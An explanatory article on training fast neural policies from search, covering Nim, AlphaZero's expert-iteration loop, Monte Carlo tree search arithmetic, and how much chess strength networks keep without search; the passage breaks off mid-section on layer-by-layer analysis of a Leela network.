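# Does training a fast policy on its own search add capability without adding information?

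## What does it mean to turn search into a fast policy?

To turn search into a fast policy, an AI program first searches for good decisions by working through what would follow from each option. This is slow, and the program must know the rules of the game, or of a formal problem such as proving a theorem. A neural network, the fast policy, then trains on those decisions until it can produce similar ones almost at once, without the search. The best-known example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go without learning from human games. The method is odd because the network becomes far more capable without being shown any fact that the rules did not already settle.

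### Rules, search and policy

The *rules* are a complete description of the legal moves, their results and what counts as success. In principle, everything else about the game follows from them. Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) applies this to chess. The game involves no chance or hidden information and must end, so every position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw. Two players of unlimited intellect would therefore agree a draw, or one would resign, before anyone moved. Shannon classed this as an existence theorem because it shows that every position has a correct result but gives no practical method for finding it.

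*Search* means working out the consequences of possible actions at the moment of decision. A *policy* takes a situation and returns an action, so search is a slow policy. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, define a policy as a distribution over the available actions, which lets it split probability between two moves of similar strength. A *fast policy* uses a small, fixed amount of computation however hard the position is. A *value estimate* predicts how well a situation will turn out for the player to move, for instance as a chance of winning. A good value estimate can be turned into a policy with little extra work, by trying each legal move and picking the one that leaves the opponent worst off.

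*Distillation* is training one system to reproduce the outputs of another. Here, the fast policy learns to reproduce the results of search. Anthony and colleagues compare this to how people get good at board games. Slow, deliberate study of positions gradually improves a player's intuition, and better intuition helps the player choose which lines of play to study.

Rules, observations and computation can each improve such a system. A chess player can find out whether a sacrifice works by computation alone, but a poker player needs observations, because they can't work out from the rules how often a particular opponent bluffs. *MPC and RL*, a set of lecture slides by Boedecker and Diehl, makes the same distinction, reserving "learning" for real experience from the environment and "planning" for simulated experience that a model generates. Slides from McGill University (2026), following the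 textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, define planning as any computation that uses a model to create or improve a policy. But learning methods also work on simulated experience, as Boedecker and Diehl point out, so the training procedure alone doesn't show whether the system received new facts.

When the model is known and the problem is small, no experience of either kind is necessary. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that dynamic programming, which solves a problem by solving its smaller parts and storing the answers, then gives the best policy outright. For larger problems, planning at the moment of decision can be slow, so the survey proposes *amortising* it into a reactive policy. This means doing the computation once, in advance, and using the result for all the decisions that follow.

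### Nim with piles of 3, 4 and 5

Nim is an example small enough to solve completely. Players take turns removing one or more objects from a single pile, and whoever takes the last object wins. Bouton (1901) named the game and solved it in *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory*. Suppose the piles hold 3, 4 and 5.

A player who has only the rules must search. There are twelve legal moves and 431,128 ways to play the game to its end, though a sensible search can skip most of them. One move cuts the 3 to 1, leaving piles of 1, 4 and 5. The opponent then has ten replies, and the player can answer each one by leaving either only two equal piles or piles of 1, 2 and 3. Whoever must move from two equal piles loses, because the other player can copy each move in the opposite pile and take the last object. Whoever must move from piles of 1, 2 and 3 also loses, because each of the six possible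 moves lets the other player leave two equal piles. So cutting the 3 to 1 wins. The other eleven moves all lose, but to be sure of that by search, a player would have to refute each one.

The same knowledge fits in a table. The first pile can hold 0 to 3 objects, the second 0 to 4 and the third 0 to 5, which makes 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 positions. We fill in the table from the end of the game. The empty board is lost for the player to move, because the opponent has just taken the last object. Every other position is won if at least one move leads to a lost position, and lost if every move leads to a won one. Each entry depends only on positions with fewer objects, so a single pass is enough, and it examines 720 moves in all. Eighteen positions are lost and 102 are won. If the table also records a winning move for each won position, such as cutting the 3 to 1 in 3, 4, 5, the player never has to search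 again. The pass is much shorter than the full list of games because many games go through the same position, and the table evaluates that position only once. A search that stores its results for the positions it has already judged is building part of this table.

In Bouton's solution, which needs neither the search nor the table, a player writes each pile's size in binary and combines the numbers with *exclusive or*. This operation puts a 1 in each column with an odd number of 1s and a 0 in each column with an even number.

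| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exclusive or = 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the result is zero, the player to move is in a losing position. Here it is 2, so there is a winning move, which the player can find by combining each pile with 2. The 3 becomes 1, the 4 becomes 6 and the 5 becomes 7. Only the 3 gets smaller, and players cannot add objects, so the winning move reduces the pile of 3 to 1. The three piles then combine to zero. Bouton calls such a position a safe combination, and 1, 4, 5 is one of the 35 in his printed list for piles under 16.

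A move changes exactly one pile, so it changes at least one column from even to odd or back, and a player who faces zero cannot leave zero. From any other position, a player can always leave zero. The player picks a pile with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and changes that 1 to a 0. This makes the pile smaller whatever happens to the digits on its right, so the player can set those digits to make every column even. Whoever first leaves zero can therefore do so on every later turn, and because the empty board is also zero, only that player can empty it.

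| Form | Held in memory | Work before play | Work per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The rules | None | Up to 431,128 lines of play at the start |
| Table | 120 entries | 720 moves examined | One look-up |
| Binary rule | A few lines | Finding the rule and proving it | Two exclusive-ors and a few comparisons |

All three find a winning move wherever one exists, so in that sense they contain the same knowledge. They differ in how much computation and memory they need, and the gap widens quickly as the game grows. With ten piles of up to fifteen objects, the table needs about 1.1 trillion entries, while the binary rule needs nine exclusive-ors, up from two with three piles.

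### The puzzle

Suppose Alice and Bob play on that ten-pile board. Alice knows the binary rule, while Bob knows only the rules of the game and has a minute to think before each move. If Alice moves first, she can force a win from fifteen in sixteen random starts, and in the remaining one she needs Bob to make only one mistake, so she will win nearly always. Her advantage is that she can find good moves quickly. She has read the same rules as Bob and sees the same piles, and he would play just as well with unlimited time.

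By the two standard measures of information, the 120 verdicts in the small table seem to add little or nothing to the rules. Shannon's measure counts only what could have turned out otherwise, and the verdict on 3, 4, 5 could not. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object, is barely larger for the table than for the rules, because a dozen lines of code can print every verdict from them. On this view, Alice has only saved herself some time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) firmly rejects the same reasoning about AlphaZero. The rules of its games and its training procedure are both simple to describe, so the two measures appear to leave its large trained network with little or no information.

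The other tempting answer is that new knowledge was created, since Bouton's paper contained something that people playing the game at American colleges and fairs did not have. Bouton writes that in 1899 Paul E. More described to him a version in which whoever takes the last counter loses, along with a correct method of play. More could not prove that the method worked. If everyone who knows the rules already has whatever follows from them, then More and every other player had the proof all along, which is strange to believe of a man who could not produce it. Finzi and colleagues group mathematicians who reason from axioms with programs that train by playing themselves, because both seem to produce something useful without receiving any data.

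Those who say nothing was learned have to explain Alice's winning record, and those who say knowledge was created have to explain where it came from, since the rules already determined all of it. The two sides can agree on every fact about Nim and still disagree about whether to credit a player with everything that follows from the information the player has, or only with what the player can produce in the time allowed.

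### Games without a formula

Nim is unusual in having a binary rule. Shannon used it as his example of a game with a simple exact evaluation, then considered the alternatives for chess. Searching to the end of the game is hopeless. With about thirty legal moves in a typical position and forty moves a side, there are some 10^120 variations, and a machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A "dictionary" of all positions would have about 10^43 entries. Shannon remarked that the entries could come from calculation or from a chess master, so the same dictionary could hold the results of computation or of observation. Nobody knew a simple exact formula for chess, and he thought there probably never would be one, because the rules are too arbitrary and complicated.

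The remaining option is to approximate. Shannon sketched an evaluation that gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, subtracted half a point for each weak pawn and added a tenth of a point for each available move. A program would look a few moves ahead and apply the formula to the positions it reached. Shannon took the principles behind those numbers from observation, in the form of chess players' accumulated experience, whereas distillation gets its approximation from the search.

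A neural network suits the job because it generalises. It is a function with many adjustable numbers, which training changes until the outputs match a set of examples. If training goes well, the outputs are also sensible for positions outside the set. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) notes that search, by contrast, plans strong actions from one position but learns nothing that carries over to others.

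In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took ten million games between people and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine of the time, assess every legal move in about 530 million positions. This produced 15 billion assessments and would have taken a single machine 8,864 days, yet the total is tiny compared with 10^43. When they drew new games from a different month, only 14.7% of the positions had appeared in the training set, mostly from the first few moves. The other 85% had no stored answer. Their largest network also could not have kept a separate entry for each assessment, because it had only 270 million adjustable numbers, about one for every 57 assessments. It must have learned something between the table and the formula, far more compact than a list of positions but not exact. Riis (2024) observes in *Overcoming a Learning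 Bottleneck in Impartial Games* that Nim's formula is easy to compute once known but hard for a network to discover by training.

### Measuring strength

The distilled policy is only approximate, so it matters how well it plays, which is usually measured by an *Elo* rating. The difference between two players' ratings gives an expected score per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. A common formula for the expected score of a player with a lead of D points is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). The official table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.76 for a lead of 200 points and 0.92 for a lead of 400. Because draws count toward the expected score, it can differ from the win rate. A score of 0.76 could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or 52 wins and 48 draws.

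A chess rating is meaningful only relative to other ratings in the same pool of players, so the difference between ratings from two pools predicts nothing. For example, the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues earned a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but 2299 against other programs there.

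## How does a system train itself on its own search?

Ruoss and colleagues could use Stockfish as a teacher. A system that starts with only the rules of a game has no strong player to copy, so it makes one by adding search to its current network. The search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, and the network trains on those moves. The improved network then guides a stronger search. Anthony and colleagues named this loop *expert iteration*, with the search as the expert and the network as the apprentice.

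### The loop

In AlphaZero, the network's adjustable numbers start out random. The program then repeats these steps:

1. The network takes in a position and outputs a *prior*, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value estimate between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win).
2. A search works through the consequences of the moves. The prior steers it towards some moves, and the value estimates score the positions it reaches.
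3. The program counts how often the search tried each move and turns the counts into probabilities. It picks a move at random with those probabilities, then searches again for the other side, and so on until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its prior moves closer to the search's probabilities and its value estimate moves closer to the result of the game.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

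*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists everything AlphaZero received about its games: the rules, a network layout that matches the grid of the board, the typical number of legal moves (which sets the amount of random exploration) and a limit on the length of a game.

### One search, with numbers

The search in step 2 is *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of positions one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position once. The program then uses the value to update the running average for every move on the path, flipping the sign at each step because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

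On the way down, the program always takes the move with the highest total of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

This is the *PUCT* rule, where s is the position and a is a move. Q(s, a) is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move, and P(s, a) is the move's prior. N(s, a) is the number of those simulations, and N(s) is the number that have gone through the position, set to 1 before the first simulation. The constant c controls how much the search explores, and *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) sets it to 1.5. The first term favours moves that have scored well, while the second favours moves with a high prior and few visits and shrinks as a move's visits increase.

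Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In a real search the values change as the tree gets deeper, but for simplicity suppose every simulation through A returns 0.02, every one through B returns 0.04 and every one through C returns 0.43, and that an untried move counts as 0. With c = 1.5, six of the first nine simulations go to A and three to B. By then the exploration term for C has grown to 1.5 × 0.1 × √9 = 0.45, so its total is 0.45, compared with 0.41 for A and 0.38 for B. The tenth simulation therefore tries C and finds that it is much better than its prior suggested, and most later simulations try C too.

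| Move | Prior | Average value | Visits after 100 simulations | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.04 | 10 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.43 | 70 | 0.7 |

At this point the three totals are almost equal, at about 0.45. A and B each have a low value and a large exploration term, while C has a high value and a very small exploration term.

### What the network takes from the search

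The program turns the visits into a policy, π, with the formula

π(a) = N(s, a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(s, b)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all legal moves b. The *temperature* τ controls how sharply the policy favours the most visited move. At τ = 1 the probabilities are the shares in the table. At τ = 0.5 they become 0.07, 0.02 and 0.91, and as τ approaches 0 all the probability goes to C. AlphaGo Zero, the program for Go that came before AlphaZero, used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game, so that the games would differ, and a value close to 0 after that. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the quantity that training then tries to make small, called the *loss*:

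(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term compares the network's value estimate, v, with the result of the game, z. The second compares its prior, p, with the search's policy. The third, weighted by k, penalizes large values of the network's adjustable numbers, θ, so that the network doesn't fit the examples too closely.

The second term is the *cross-entropy*. With logarithms to base 2, it is the average number of bits needed to record a move from the search's policy in a code designed for the prior. Such a code uses −log₂ p(a) bits for move a, which is 0.74 for A, 1.74 for B and 3.32 for C. The average is 0.2 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 1.74 + 0.7 × 3.32 = 2.65 bits. Even a network that matched the search's policy perfectly would need 1.16 bits, the *entropy* of that policy, because the policy is spread over three moves. Training can reduce only the difference between the two figures, because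 the entropy doesn't depend on the network, a fact that Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) use in *Beyond Search-Imitation*.

Here the difference is 1.49 bits, which is how much the network gains from the search if it fits this target exactly. The search involved no observation, since the rules supplied the positions in the tree and the network supplied their values. Adding up such differences over a training run can still give an estimate of how much information the network has absorbed.

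A standard network gives each move a score and converts the scores into probabilities. One training step changes the scores in proportion to π − p, raising C's score by 0.6 very small units and lowering A's by 0.4 and B's by 0.2. The step does this by adjusting weights that the network uses in every position, so moves that resemble C gain probability elsewhere too.

A simpler target would be the most visited move alone, which here means 0, 0 and 1. Anthony and colleagues compared the two targets in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They trained one network on each target, using 100,000 searched positions. The networks predicted the search's move about equally well, with error rates of 47.7% for visit shares and 47.0% for the single move. But the network trained on visit shares was 50 ± 13 Elo stronger. They suggest this is because training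 on visit shares penalizes a network less for confusing two moves that the search found about equally good, so training concentrates on the decisions that matter.

### Why the search beats its own guide

The argument that a network can learn from a search that relies on the same network comes from *policy iteration*, an older method that alternates between estimating how well the current policy does from each position and using the estimates to choose better moves. If the estimates are exact, a player who switches to the move with the highest value and then goes back to the old policy does at least as well as before. The same holds at every position, so switching everywhere can't make the policy worse. Expert iteration is an approximate version of this method, and its search improves the policy over several moves at once instead of one, as *Policy Gradient Search* points out.

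A network's estimates aren't exact, so the guarantee no longer applies. Silver and colleagues say only that the search "usually" picks much stronger moves than the network alone.

A system can train itself on its own search partly because the rules determine the result wherever a search reaches the end of a game, and that result can be used to correct the network. A network with random weights can't tell a good position from a bad one, but a search that starts a few moves from the end finds real wins and losses. Once the network has learned to recognise those positions, a search that starts a little earlier can rely on its estimates of them. Values spread backwards from the end of the game, much as they did in the table for Nim, but here they are approximate and the network has to generalise from a small sample of positions.

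Monte Carlo tree search also averages over many positions, and Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors then tend to cancel out. Most chess programs before AlphaZero used *minimax*, which assumes that each side will choose its best move at every step and passes the value of the resulting position back to the start. If the network badly overrates one position, minimax is likely to pick that position and pass the error back with its value.

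A player trained by self-play also risks learning only how to beat itself. Anthony and colleagues report no sign of this in Hex. They credit the search, which considers several replies to each move it recommends rather than only the reply the current opponent would choose.

### How the gains build on each other

If the network in the example fits its target exactly, its new prior is 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. Another search of 100 simulations, with the same values as before, then visits A 5 times, B 2 times and C 93 times. The first search used 30 simulations on A and B, while the second uses only 7, so it can look further into the replies to C. Each round of training saves the next search from repeating work, and the search can use the freed simulations to discover something new.

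This idea predates deep learning. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) described a program that learned from its own look-ahead in two ways. One was to store each position it met in play, along with the score from a search three moves deep. When a later search ended on a stored position, the program used the stored score, which already took three more moves into account, so the search in effect reached six moves ahead. The program could then store that better score too. It came to play openings very well and to recognise most won and lost endings, but its middle game hardly improved. It had stored about 53,000 positions, and Samuel estimated that it would need at least twenty times as many.

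Samuel's other method was to generalise. The program scored a position by adding up 16 weighted features, which it selected from 38 that Samuel had written. After each move it changed the weights to bring the earlier position's score closer to the score that look-ahead had produced. He observed that a perfect score would be as good as always looking ahead to the end of the game. For practice, a version called Alpha adjusted its weights while playing against a version called Beta, whose weights stayed fixed during play. Whenever Alpha won, Beta took over its weights. The program could learn to beat the person who wrote it in 8 to 10 hours of play. But it learned only to evaluate positions, so it still had to search for every move.

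Expert iteration replaced the hand-written features with a deep network and trained a policy as well. In Hex, a search with the trained policy won 97% of its games against the same search without it. The network halved the speed of the search, but this mattered little, because doubling the number of simulations without the network won only 56% of games. Policies from later in training, playing without search, also comfortably beat the searches from earlier in training. According to Anthony and colleagues, the speed of learning depends on how much stronger the search is than the policy and on how much of that gap the policy closes in each round.

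DeepMind independently developed the same loop for AlphaGo Zero and used about 100,000 times as much computation in training. Starting from random play, the program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, with 1,600 simulations for each move. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. As a safeguard, a new network took over self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best network.

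AlphaZero dropped that test, updated a single network continually and used 800 simulations a move. It lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. Generating its training games took 5,000 of Google's specialised processors.

By September 2026 the method was cheap enough for one person to run. Braun trained a chess program from random numbers in two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics cards. Renting the machine cost $43.20, not counting the experiments that led to the final design. The program played 3.25 million games and ran roughly 100 billion simulations. On a scale based on Stockfish, it reached a rating of 3,251 with 100,000 simulations a move, compared with 1,658 with no search. Training began with 300 simulations a move, because even a small search can improve a weak network, and increased to 600 by the end. The program also chose most of its training examples by how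 much the search had changed the network's move probabilities, so it favoured positions with a large gap, like the 1.49 bits above.

### When the search teaches nothing, or the wrong thing

A search can be too short. After nine simulations in the example, the visit counts are 6, 3 and 0. A network trained on them would learn to give C no probability, although C is the best move and the original prior gave it some.

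Braun found that even reasonably accurate short searches can hold training back. He trained a predictor to set the number of simulations for each position, giving few to easy positions and many to difficult ones. For about the same average compute, the resulting targets were closer to those of a very deep search, but the networks trained on them were roughly 60 to 100 Elo weaker. Braun suggests that a short search in an easy position mostly repeats the network's prior, so its result may be correct but adds little new for the network to learn.

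Search can also miss a good move because the exploration term is proportional to the prior. If the prior of C were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the search wouldn't try C at all in AlphaZero's 800 simulations, and training would then push the prior even lower. To prevent this, AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise into the prior at the start of each search, with a weight of one quarter. Any move may then be tried, though the search can still reject it.

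The most serious failures occur when the loop replaces the actual results of games with its own estimates. An earlier version of Braun's program searched the final positions of very long games less deeply, and left them out of training so that these noisy positions wouldn't dominate it. The network then often failed to win games in which it was ahead, and more games reached the length limit without a result. The program labelled every position in those games with the value from a short search near the end. At the worst point, around 30% of games hit the limit, and more than a third of new training positions carried one of these substitute results. The network was learning from its own estimates, and as they got worse, even fewer games reached a proper end.

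Braun brought back the endgame positions and ran a full search wherever a game was cut off. The program recovered, but he made several other changes at the same time, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed.

Samuel had run into a similar problem. Once his program scored every position with two kings against one as a win, its scores didn't favor the moves that finished the game. He solved this by reducing each position's score slightly for every move between it and the current position, which made a quick win worth more than a slow one. Braun's program does the same, multiplying the score by 0.99 per move, although he didn't show that this helps by itself.

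### Guiding a search and playing alone

In the training loop, the network guides the next search. A fast policy has to play without search, so imitating a search is not quite the right training for it. Miłosz and colleagues identify two mismatches, one in the target and one in the positions.

The training target records how often the search visited each move, which can differ from how highly the search valued it. In the example, B has a higher value than A but only half as many visits, because the old prior favoured A. A network that copies the visits will rank A above B. Even when the search correctly identifies the best move, that move may not suit a player that doesn't search. For example, C might win only if the player finds several difficult moves afterwards. A search would find them, but the network alone might not, and it could then do better with a safer move.

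*Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates* (Soemers, Piette and colleagues, 2019) trained policies on the search's value estimates instead of its visit counts. Across a variety of board games, these policies were at least as strong as those trained on visit counts, and in some games significantly stronger. The policies only added up weighted features, so the result may not carry over to deep networks. Visit counts also have an advantage inside the loop, because the next search needs a sensible prior for every move, including those the last search rejected. If the policy put all its probability on one move, the next search would be unlikely to check the others.

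The mismatch in positions arises because the search plays the training games. When the network plays alone, it makes mistakes that the search would have avoided, and these lead to positions that were rare in training, where it is more likely to go wrong again. Expert iteration, as described by Anthony and colleagues, reduces the problem by letting the network play the games and using the search only to find the moves it should have made. In their Hex experiments, three more batches of 100,000 positions each from the network's own play added 120 Elo, though some of that gain must have come from having four times as much data.

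In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty when they trained language models on records of board-game searches. In one of their methods, the model writes its own answer, and a fixed teacher that can see the search record provides a target for each word or part of a word.

To measure how much the mismatches weaken a chess network, Miłosz and colleagues took a strong network trained on visit counts and had it play itself without search, rewarding it for good results. After 2,000 training steps, the best version had gained 16.6 ± 8.3 Elo. That is probably an overestimate, since they picked the best of several versions. Before this training, the network had often come close to the right move, ranking the solution second in 71% of the puzzles it failed.

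Another version, trained on puzzle solutions alone, solved 96.8% of the test puzzles, up from 93.9%, but its rating in games fell by 258 Elo. This is likely because most positions in a real game, unlike those in puzzles, have no winning move to find.

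## How much strength remains when the search is taken away?

A program such as AlphaZero can play with its search switched off, and the drop in its Elo rating shows how much of its strength came from searching. Researchers do this in two ways. The stricter method runs the network once and plays the move with the highest prior. The other runs the network once for each legal move, about thirty times in a typical position, and plays the move with the best value estimate. Researchers usually call both methods searchless, although the second is a search one move deep.

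### One tournament, with and without search

Ruoss and colleagues included both versions in a single tournament. The players were Stockfish, AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero (an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method) and the researchers' own networks, trained on ChessBench, their collection of Stockfish assessments. Those networks are *transformers*, the design behind most language models. They take a position and one legal move and predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning, so they also run once for each move. Each pair of players played 400 games, starting from standard openings.

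| Network | Policy alone | Value estimates alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 (400 simulations) |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 (400 simulations) |
| Largest transformer | – | 2299 | 2711 (Stockfish, its teacher) |

By the Elo formula, AlphaZero's policy alone would score about 2 points in 100 games against AlphaZero with search. Leela's policy would score about 4 against Leela with search, and the transformer about 9 against Stockfish. AlphaZero loses 693 Elo points without search, and Leela loses 566. Looking one move ahead recovers 215 of those points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela.

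Comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows. AlphaZero's network is about a tenth the size of the largest transformer, and the programs' training methods differ. AlphaZero and Leela also receive the earlier moves of the game, which help them avoid draws by repetition, while the transformer receives little more than the current board.

The transformer also had some help from search, so its rating of 2299 is not quite the strength of the network alone. Its training data gave every forced checkmate the same score of 100%, so in a won position it could switch from one winning plan to another without ever giving checkmate. To prevent this, when the network's five best moves all scored above 99%, the program used Stockfish to confirm the scores and then choose among the moves.

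### Why one network has two ratings

The same transformer earned a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Stockfish, with the settings used to train the transformer, earned 2713 there, almost entirely against other programs. Taken at face value, these ratings put the transformer 182 points above Stockfish, yet in the tournament it was 412 points weaker.

The ratings come from separate pools. These stay on the same scale only if members of one pool often play members of the other, and few people on Lichess play against programs.

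Ruoss and colleagues suggest two other explanations. People tend to resign when they are clearly losing, while programs play on, so against programs the transformer has to finish the games it is winning. It also makes occasional tactical blunders, and people may punish fewer of them. Chess masters who reviewed its games could explain most of its losses to programs by a single blunder in each game. If the rating scales are simply misaligned, 2895 against people and 2299 against programs could describe the same strength. If resignations and unpunished blunders explain the gap, the transformer really does perform better against people, and a single rating can't describe its strength against both. The ratings come from only 174 games against people and 228 against programs, and they don't distinguish between these explanations.

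Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for searchless networks. The evidence comes almost entirely from fast online games, and none of these networks has a rating from classical games, where players have much longer to think.

A player's rating can change even when the reference player's rating stays fixed. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) quote an earlier ChessBench rating of 1620 for AlphaZero's policy. Its current rating is 1777, which is 157 points higher, although the largest transformer is rated 2299 in both cases. A difference of that size between two papers means little unless the players met in the same tournament.

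### From no search to 100,000 simulations

The loss also depends on how much search the program had to begin with. Braun measured this for his low-cost chess program by playing it against Stockfish 13, with fixed limits on how many positions Stockfish could examine.

| Simulations per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy alone) | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
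| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first 100 simulations provide half of the total gain of 1,593 points, and the last 90,000 provide less than a tenth. The individual steps are uncertain because each rating comes from a match of only 100 games. Braun played two matches at each level and preferred the rating from the closer one. With 100 simulations, the other match gives the program a rating of 2,328, which is 128 points lower.

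The policy alone is about 800 points weaker than a short search and 1,600 points weaker than a very long one. It still scored 44% against a version of Stockfish that examined 1,000 positions for every move, though Stockfish uses much less computation to evaluate a position than this network uses in a single run.

Braun also distilled the finished program into a network about 13 times smaller, with about 470,000 parameters. The student trained on stored search results and game outcomes from 20 million positions. It reached 2,697 with 10,000 simulations and 2,873 with 100,000, roughly 400 points below the larger network each time. Both figures include search, so they show how much strength is lost when a smaller network guides the search, not how well the student would play alone.

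Search didn't make up for the weaker guide in Braun's other tests either. An earlier student trailed its teacher by 176 points when both used 25 simulations, and by 258 when both used 250. Braun's explanation is that a longer search benefits more from a better prior.

### The strongest network without search

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest searchless version of Leela. Its transformer handles each of the 64 squares separately and adjusts the links between squares to suit the position. The adjustment matters because a bishop on the long diagonal, for example, can closely connect opposite corners of the board. The network trained on stored games in which an older Leela network had searched 600 positions for each move.

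Monroe and colleagues entered the new network in a tournament with the ChessBench transformers, fixing the largest transformer's rating at 2299. The new network was rated 2374 ± 37 when it chose moves by policy alone and 2466 ± 36 when it used value estimates. It therefore outplayed the largest ChessBench transformer with a single run per position, while that transformer needs a run for every legal move. An older Leela network of about the same size, with a design borrowed from image recognition, was rated only 2096 by policy and 2168 by value.

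The newer network's rating lead over the older one shrank from 278 points to between 105 and 112 when both used search. This seems to conflict with Braun's finding that search widens the gap between two networks. But about half of the games with search ended in draws, which hold down rating differences between very strong players. The two sides also had equal time, whereas Braun gave his networks equal numbers of simulations. Search may have corrected some of the older network's errors, or wins may be harder to get at that level.

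### What the network gets wrong

Miłosz and colleagues started their self-play training without search from this same network. Their tests show that the network has trouble with positions where it has a forced checkmate. They counted a success only if every move it chose kept the mate available.

| Moves to checkmate | Solved by the original network |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
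| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

A longer mate gives the network more chances to make a mistake, but that explains only part of the decline. After the right first move in a mate in five, the network still has a mate in four to solve. If those positions are about as hard as the other mates in four, its solve rates of 58.0% for mates in five and 77.2% for mates in four imply that it finds the first move of a mate in five about 75% of the time. The same calculation gives 83% for a mate in four and 99% for a mate in two. The network is less likely to find the right first move when the mate is further away, and those are the moves that a search would check.

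Self-play helped a little. The version that Miłosz and colleagues favour solved 81% of the mates in four and raised accuracy on ordinary puzzles from 93.9% to 94.9%. It gained only 11.7 ± 8.3 Elo, while removing search had lost hundreds, though longer training might recover more. Almost all the gains came in positions where the original network had nearly chosen the right move. Among the positions it had got wrong, self-play corrected about 41% of those in which the right move already had a probability above 30%, but none of the 390 in which that probability was below 5%. The training seems to have reordered the leading candidates without adding much ability to find moves that the network had given a low probability.

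Puzzle scores are a poor guide to how much strength remains without search. Training on puzzles alone made the network weaker in games. In ChessBench, the largest transformer solved 95.4% of the puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero with search (95.6%), but AlphaZero was 171 points stronger.

### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that solves more than half of the mate-in-five positions it is given without search may have learned patterns that usually go with a win. It may also have learned to work out some of the later moves internally, in which case part of the search has moved into the network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found evidence of such look-ahead in an earlier Leela transformer (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*). They used 22,500 puzzles that the transformer solved and a smaller network did not, because simple patterns were less likely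 to be enough to solve them. Each puzzle's best line included at least a first move, the opponent's reply and a follow-up.

In their main experiment, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that spoiled the solution. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced its internal numbers for a single square with those from the changed position. If the network didn't use the follow-up move, the square where that move lands should matter no more than most others. But replacing the numbers for that square lowered the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut its probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the one where the first move lands, produced an average drop of only 0.55.

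Jenner and colleagues also found a link that often carries information from the follow-up's square back to the square of the first move. Setting this link to zero, one number out of about 1.5 million of its kind, lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple predictor they trained on the network's internal numbers identified the follow-up move with 92% accuracy. The two interventions are stronger evidence than the predictor, because they show that the network's choice depends on this information, not just that the information is present.

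Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose puzzles likely to show look-ahead, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers more than one line of play. How much it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

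This internal look-ahead is still part of a fast policy, because the network applies the same 15 layers of computation to every position, easy or hard. An ordinary search can run for longer and uses the rules to generate each position exactly. Ruoss and colleagues found that adding layers, which might let a network look further ahead, stopped helping beyond a certain depth. When they kept the total size of a small transformer the same, its puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32.

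### Moves found and then rejected

Sometimes the network finds the winning move internally but plays another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues. They applied its final step, which turns internal numbers into move probabilities, to each layer's output to see which move the network would play if it stopped there. Stopping after the twelfth of the 15 layers gave a rating of only 1117, compared with 2268 for the complete network, so the last three layers add about half of its rating.

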